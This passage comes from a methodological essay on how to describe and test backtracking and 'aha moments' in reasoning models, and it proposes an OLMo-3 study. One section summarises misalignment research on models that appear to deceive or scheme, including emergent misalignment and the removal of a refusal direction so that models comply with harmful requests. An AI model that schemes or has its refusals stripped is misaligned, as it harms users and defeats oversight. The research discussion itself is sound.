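Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that critics often compare machines with an exaggerated picture of human ability, a mistake he calls anthropofabulation. Comparisons with animals have had the same problem. In some, the human subjects sat in a caregiver's lap while the chimpanzees faced strangers behind Plexiglas, and researchers overlooked how much the friendlier setting might have helped the humans. Buckner also distrusts phrases such as "real learning" and "genuine intelligence", because critics can make the standard stricter each time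 a machine meets it.

Buckner wrote before reasoning models existed and deliberately left language out, but his point about standards also applies to reasoning traces. A critic might accept self-correction as genuine only if the trace reports its actual cause. Most of the people who solved Maier's two-cord problem after he set a cord swinging would fail that test, because they didn't mention the swinging cord when explaining how they found the solution.

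Millière and Rathkopf describe two related mistakes. The first is to assume that a model that fails a test lacks the ability being tested, when something else may have caused the failure. In one study, people outperformed language models on sentences with clauses nested inside each other, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better. The 750-token limit in d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's mathematics prompt may similarly have hidden an ability to recover from mistakes.

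The other mistake, called mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss an ability because the model's method differs from the human one. A model that checks a product by computing it eleven times is still checking, as long as the method works reliably on new problems.

This argument is a good defence of "verifies" and "backtracks", but it doesn't support calling the model humanlike. If an ability can be real without working as it does in people, then showing that a model has it doesn't show that the model works as people do. Millière and Rathkopf suggest using human abilities as a guide to what to look for, and expect researchers to end up with categories that fit machines better.

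The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a different defence of human terms. A chess program's moves are usually much easier to predict by supposing that it wants to protect its queen than by working through its code. Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires in order to predict its behaviour. He thought there was little more to having beliefs than being reliably predictable in this way.

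On this view, you can use human terms for a model if the predictions they imply come true. If a model has "realised" that it made a sign error, it should fix the sign, stop relying on the old result and become more likely to reach the answer that follows from the correction. If it has had an "aha" about its method, the method should change, but it doesn't change in the lines that DeepSeek published. Even successful predictions don't show that the process is humanlike, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

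### What each term commits you to

The terms people use for traces differ a good deal in how much they claim.

| Term | What you are claiming about the model |
|---|---|
| Writes "wait" or "aha" | The word is in the trace |
| Checks | It repeats a step or tests a result, whether or not this affects the answer |
| Backtracks | It drops an approach and returns to an earlier point |
| Verifies | It checks a result and, in the stricter sense, establishes that the result is right |
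| Corrects itself | It made an error and replaced it with something right |
| Realises that it made an error | It made an error, and its internal state came to reflect this |
| Has an aha moment | Its representation of the problem changed suddenly, and in the everyday sense, it felt something |
| Thinks | Anything from producing useful intermediate text to having conscious thoughts |

Definitions can change these commitments, as DeepSeek's did when its revised report used "aha moment" for a rise in the word "wait".

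"Realises" is especially easy to misuse, because you can only realise something that is true. The model in Qwen Pilot's example double-checked a correct answer and replaced it with a wrong one, so it would be false to say it realised it had made a mistake. "Verifies" can mislead in the same way, since a model can check a wrong answer and approve it. If you mean only that the model did the sum again, "checks" is safer.

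## Evidence each kind of claim needs

The claim that reinforcement learning taught a model to backtrack as people do needs evidence of presence, function, origin and resemblance. The table gives a standard for each, using backtracking as the example, and its last column gives wording that a study meeting the standard could use.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Nearest rival explanation, and a control for it | Result that would refute the claim | Wording it supports |
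|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Coders who don't know which model wrote each trace find backtracking in a random sample and agree well beyond chance | The model writes "wait" without changing course. Include passages with the word but no change, and changes without the word | Coders find almost no changes of course in a sample large enough to catch rare ones | "The model backtracks in 12% of its traces" |
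| Function | Allowing or preventing the step at random changes how often the answer is right | Any extra text would help as much. Compare with equally long text that keeps the old approach | Accuracy is the same either way, within a narrow margin | "Backtracking makes right answers more likely on these problems" |
| Origin | Coders compare the base model with several reinforcement learning runs that started from it, and the training data are known | The model copied the habit, or the training procedure produced it whatever the reward. Add a trace-tuned model and runs with random rewards | The base model backtracks as often and as selectively, or random rewards produce the same change | "Reinforcement learning made backtracking more frequent" (or "more selective") |
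| Resemblance | People attempt the same problems, coders apply the same scheme, and the model is closer to people after reinforcement learning than before | Any solver this accurate would look similar. Add an equally accurate model with different training, and measure how much people differ from one another | The distance from people stays the same or grows | "Reinforcement learning brought the timing of backtracking closer to that of these students" |

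The claim that reinforcement learning gave a model a humanlike strategy needs all four kinds of evidence, for the same behaviour in the same model. Calling the behaviour a strategy also requires evidence that the model backtracks selectively. So far, much of the evidence on function comes from models trained to imitate R1, the best evidence on origin comes from OLMo-3 and small artificial tasks, and most comparisons with people used fully trained models. Together, these results don't establish the full claim for any one model.

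A refutation needs enough data to rule out any effect large enough to matter. Suppose a model answers correctly about half the time, and a researcher samples 100 continuations with a reasoning step and 100 without it. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points, so the step could improve accuracy by 10 points even if the samples show no difference. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 770 continuations of each kind.

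### A proposal from research on misalignment

The closest published standards come from research on AI systems that seem to deceive, scheme or protect themselves. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, argue that many such studies claim more than their methods can support. They distinguish three levels of evidence:

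- Behavioural evidence establishes how often a model does something, under stated conditions and a stated scoring method.
- Functional evidence establishes that the behaviour reliably has a consequence that matters for safety, such as misleading people.
- Causal-mechanistic evidence establishes why the behaviour happens, by changing the suspected cause and testing the alternatives.

Research on refusals is an example of evidence at the causal level. Researchers found a direction in models' activations that controls refusals. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, but their general abilities barely changed.

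The levels don't build on each other, because a study can identify a narrow cause without showing any wider harm. Readers tend to take words like "deception" as claims about causes, but most studies that use them have only behavioural evidence.

Gupta and colleagues make twelve recommendations. The main ones are to define the behaviour in measurable terms, say what the definition excludes, and state the intended level of evidence at the start. Researchers should also check LLM judges against people, vary the prompts and sampling settings, test rival explanations, and intervene before claiming a cause. If the evidence still falls short, they should weaken the conclusion. Researchers using the accompanying checklist also write down two to five other explanations for the behaviour.

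Two of the paper's experiments on emergent misalignment show why this matters. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. In one experiment, the researchers scored the same responses with different judges and different rules for borderline scores, and the rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. In the other, they fine-tuned a Llama model on harmless text expressing unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.88% of its coherent responses still counted as misaligned. A similar rate after training on harmful text therefore wouldn't show that the harmful content caused the misalignment.

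Most of this applies to reasoning strategies too. The harmless fine-tuning is a control, like a run with random rewards, since both show what training does without the supposed cause. But the three levels don't match the four claims very well. Functional evidence about misalignment often requires human participants, whereas researchers need only the model to test whether a reasoning step helps produce an answer. The causal level covers both training signals and internal mechanisms, but a researcher could show that reinforcement learning increased backtracking without knowing how the network backtracks. None of the levels concerns resemblance to people, although the paper cites a review in which eight of nine safety benchmarks had no human baseline.

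The paper also answers the objection that waiting for strong evidence of a catastrophic risk could be disastrous. Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioural evidence can justify precautions, as long as nobody describes it as settled. The objection is weaker for claims about reasoning strategies, because waiting to call a model's backtracking humanlike would do little harm.

Some researchers argue, more relevantly, that early rigour stifles exploration because a young field needs loose observations to find out what is worth testing. Gupta and colleagues agree, but want researchers to label such work as exploratory. DeepSeek's algebra passage supports both points, since it was a single example with no controls but prompted much useful research. A rule against publishing it would have done harm, but DeepSeek could easily have called it a hypothesis.

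Researchers can register predictions in advance and still make discoveries. Kou and colleagues found that OLMo-3's revision markers became better at separating errors from correct steps, with $d'$ rising from 0.57 to 1.09 in their registered test, which counted any such marker, not just "wait". The result was more convincing because they had registered the opposite prediction.

### Three published claims

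DeepSeek's evidence for R1-Zero's "aha moment" doesn't meet any of the four standards. Its evidence of presence is one passage and a count of words associated with reflection, with no blind coding. DeepSeek reported no experiment that removed the passage and let the model continue, no run with random rewards, and no human solutions to the same problems. The evidence does support the narrower claim that R1-Zero used more of these words during reinforcement learning, and that at least one response announced an "aha moment" and started over.

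*SRPO* (2025), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, makes a similar claim based on another keyword count. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B with a variant of GRPO, first on mathematics and then on programming as well. The model scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for a model DeepSeek trained from the same base with about ten times as many steps.

One study measured reflection using a list of words and phrases for rechecking, hesitating and exploring. The hesitation group includes "wait", "maybe" and "but". Any response that contained a listed word or phrase counted as an "aha response". The study found that reflection became more frequent during training and concluded that the model had developed an ability to verify its own work. It described the reflection as "analogous to human cognitive processes".

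A single "but" can make a response count as an "aha response", and longer responses have more chances to include one. If a model used listed words at random, at a constant rate of one per thousand tokens, about 39% of its 500-token responses would contain at least one, compared with 95% of its 3,000-token responses. The share of "aha responses" would more than double even though the model used the words at the same rate. Kou and colleagues found that "wait" stayed rare in nearly all the zero-RL runs they tested on similar base models, so it would help to know how much of the hesitation group was "but".

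Another experiment in *SRPO* gives better evidence of where reflection came from. When the researchers trained the same base model only on mathematics, its responses grew longer, and the model rechecked its steps on mathematics problems and tried to reason step by step on programming tasks. When they trained it only on programming, its responses stayed much shorter and showed little explicit reasoning. The training problems therefore seem to affect whether reflection appears, but *SRPO* reports only example responses and response lengths, not a coded count of reflection.

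The paper also includes a response in which the model solves a mathematics problem and then writes a program to verify the solution. The researchers could have tested whether the program helped by deleting it or changing its result and letting the model finish. They report no such test, and no human data to support the analogy with people. Their figures show that a larger share of responses contained at least one word from the list as training went on.

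Gandhi and colleagues make a different kind of claim, that a model's initial behaviours cause its later improvement. Their evidence is much stronger because they changed what Llama had learned before reinforcement learning and compared the results. It supports the conclusion that first training Llama on examples containing backtracking and verification made it gain more from reinforcement learning on Countdown than training it on examples with empty reasoning did.

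The researchers intervened on training and not on individual steps, so the experiment doesn't show that any particular check in a trace produced the right answer. It also can't establish resemblance to human reasoning, since they collected no human attempts at Countdown.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to two early versions of the OLMo-3 base model. The version with too little reasoning data in its mid-training didn't learn to write longer responses, which they took as evidence that it wasn't backtracking or verifying. The result fits Gandhi and colleagues' claim, but response length is a poor substitute for labelling those behaviours in the responses.

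### A study that could support the full claim

OLMo-3 7B is a good model for a study that tests all four claims together. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the model's training data, code and checkpoints from every stage. It also removed test questions from the mid-training data and the reinforcement learning problems. When Ai2 trained the base model with random rewards, scores on its benchmarks didn't improve, so the accuracy gains are hard to explain as something random rewards would also produce. The new study would still need to code the reasoning traces from random-reward runs for reflection, since reflection could change even if accuracy doesn't.

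However, the released base model's mid-training data already include reasoning traces written by GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, some of which the developers designed to teach self-awareness, evaluation and backtracking. One of the "backtracking" tasks is to start with an answer and work back to the original problem, which is different from abandoning a failed approach. If this model backtracks more after reinforcement learning, it may just be doing more of what it learned from those traces.

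The study would therefore need a second base model, made by repeating mid-training without the traces. Ettinger and colleagues tried something similar on an intermediate version. Removing both the traces and the instruction data lowered the average mathematics score from 48.7 to 43.1. A weaker model produces fewer right answers for reinforcement learning to reward, so the researchers should replace the traces with direct solutions to the same problems. They would also have to repeat the next stage, which teaches the model to handle long documents, because that stage reuses some of the mid-training data.

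The researchers would run reinforcement learning on each base model five times with correct rewards and five times with random ones, changing the random seed each time. Repeated runs are necessary because most published results, including Kou and colleagues' measurements on OLMo-3, come from a single run of each recipe. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) has already run the random-reward control from more than one starting point, using OLMo-2 checkpoints from before and after mid-training.

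Five runs with correct rewards and five with random rewards are enough for a simple test. If the reward made no difference, the chance that every correct-reward run would show more backtracking than every random-reward run is 1 in 252, because there are 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. With three runs of each kind, the chance is 1 in 20, so even that result would be weak evidence.

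Each base model also needs a copy fine-tuned on traces that include failed attempts and recoveries. In the mathematical model in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026), training on expert solutions alone can fail to teach efficient backtracking, because the expert never reaches a dead end. Training on traces from an RLVR-trained model does transfer the skill. If the trace-tuned copy matched the reward-trained models in wording, but not in when it backtracked or how well it recovered, that would show that learning from rewards had taught something the traces did not.

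### Measuring it in models and people

The researchers would write the coding scheme, the main comparisons and the thresholds before training begins. They would train the models on mathematics, then test both the models and human participants on the Game of 24 and on a puzzle with invented rules. In the Game of 24, coders can identify a backtrack from the numbers alone. The invented puzzle would test whether the strategy transfers to problems unlike those used in training. Neither the models nor the participants could have memorised its solutions.

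Researchers would also sort the puzzles before training by how often a promising first move leads to a dead end. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) shows why an overall count of backtracking isn't enough. It compared versions of a small reasoning model on the same 80 problems, with 100 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning barely changed average trace length or total backtracking, but the model backtracked more in correct attempts and less in incorrect ones.

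The paper concludes that training moved backtracking towards puzzles the model could solve. That may be right, but backtracking in correct attempts could also have risen partly because the model learned to solve harder puzzles on which it already backtracked a lot. Those attempts would now count as correct and raise the average. Comparing the same groups of puzzles before and after training avoids this problem.

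To test what backtracking does, the researchers would pick 300 points where a model might either backtrack or continue. At each point they would have the model write several possible next steps, and blind coders would sort these into backtracks and continuations. The researchers would then choose one kind at random and have the model finish the solution from there. The model would write the steps itself because Macar and colleagues found that models often ignore sentences written by hand. The researchers would also record whether a model made to continue backtracked soon afterwards, since that would hide some of the benefit of backtracking.

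Sampling 100 completions of each kind at each of 300 places takes 60,000 completions per model, about as many as *SRPO* sampled in seven or eight training steps. Even if the true effect typically varied by 20 percentage points between places, the average would have a margin of error of about 2.4 points.

To test whether the models' reasoning resembles people's, researchers would have 200 people attempt the same puzzles as the models while thinking aloud. They would split the people at random into two groups and use the difference between the groups to judge how closely they could reasonably expect a model to match people. They would then measure how much each base model and each trained model differed from people in how often they backtracked, how long they spent on a failing approach, and which puzzles made them change course.

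The full claim would hold for these models if correct rewards made backtracking more selective than random rewards did, backtracking improved accuracy, and the trained models resembled people more closely on both puzzles than their base models and the trace-tuned models did. If the trace-tuned models resembled people just as closely, imitation would explain the resemblance equally well. If only the comparison with people failed, reinforcement learning would have taught a useful strategy that isn't especially humanlike.

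Even a complete success wouldn't show that reinforcement learning created backtracking from nothing, because both base models would still have been trained on text by people who change their minds.

### Cost and access

The computing costs below assume Ettinger and colleagues' price of $2 an hour for an H100 GPU and their reported training speed for the 7B model.

| Part of the study | GPU-hours | Cost |
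|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last two stages of base training without traces (150 billion tokens) | 5,400 | $11,000 |
| Twenty reinforcement learning runs | 15,300 | $31,000 |
| Optional: repeat pretraining without examples of people changing their minds (5.9 trillion tokens) | 214,000 | $430,000 |

The estimate for reinforcement learning is the least certain. It is based on the 763 GPU-hours that *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports for one run on a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. A run with long mathematical responses could cost several times as much. In a much larger run, Ettinger and colleagues continued training their 32-billion-parameter model for 21 days on 224 GPUs, which would cost about $226,000 at the same price per GPU-hour.

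The human data would be cheaper. Paying 200 participants $15 each for an hour would cost $3,000. Coding the transcripts takes more effort. Wurgaft and colleagues' coders needed about ten minutes per Game of 24 transcript, so at that rate 100 transcripts from people and 100 from each of the eight kinds of model would take each coder about 150 hours. The models' traces may well be longer than the human transcripts, which would add to that time.

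Repeating pretraining takes a lot of compute, and someone would first have to find and remove the relevant passages from trillions of tokens of text. A smaller model would make this more practical. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, describes five fully open base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on eight GPUs. Ai2 reports that even the smallest models improve substantially at mathematics with further training, but a model that small might never learn to backtrack usefully, so a negative result would be weak evidence about larger models.

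Testing a second family of models would show whether the result depends on OLMo-3. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists OLMo-2 7B and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 8B as having known training data and a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Open data can help researchers trace a behaviour to particular kinds of text. In *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, Ai2 describes a project that linked social reasoning in its models to interpersonal writing with a lot of dialogue.

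Outside researchers can do very little of this with a closed model. They can compare its answers and mistakes with people's, and they can code its reasoning traces if the developer shows them in full. If the developer shows only summaries, the coding would measure the summaries rather than the traces. Testing whether the written reasoning affects the answer requires a service that will continue from an edited trace. Testing whether reinforcement learning produced the strategies requires the base model, the training data and the ability to repeat the training. Without the base model, outside researchers can't measure whether reinforcement learning made the model more humanlike.

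Models with public weights but undisclosed training data allow only part of the study. Researchers can intervene on the models' reasoning traces. If the developer has released the base model, they can also compare it with the trained one and run their own reinforcement learning. But they can't check whether the base model learned the behaviour from reasoning traces, a problem Kou and colleagues had with Qwen3-4B. A developer could run the whole study on its own closed model, but other researchers couldn't verify its account of the training data.
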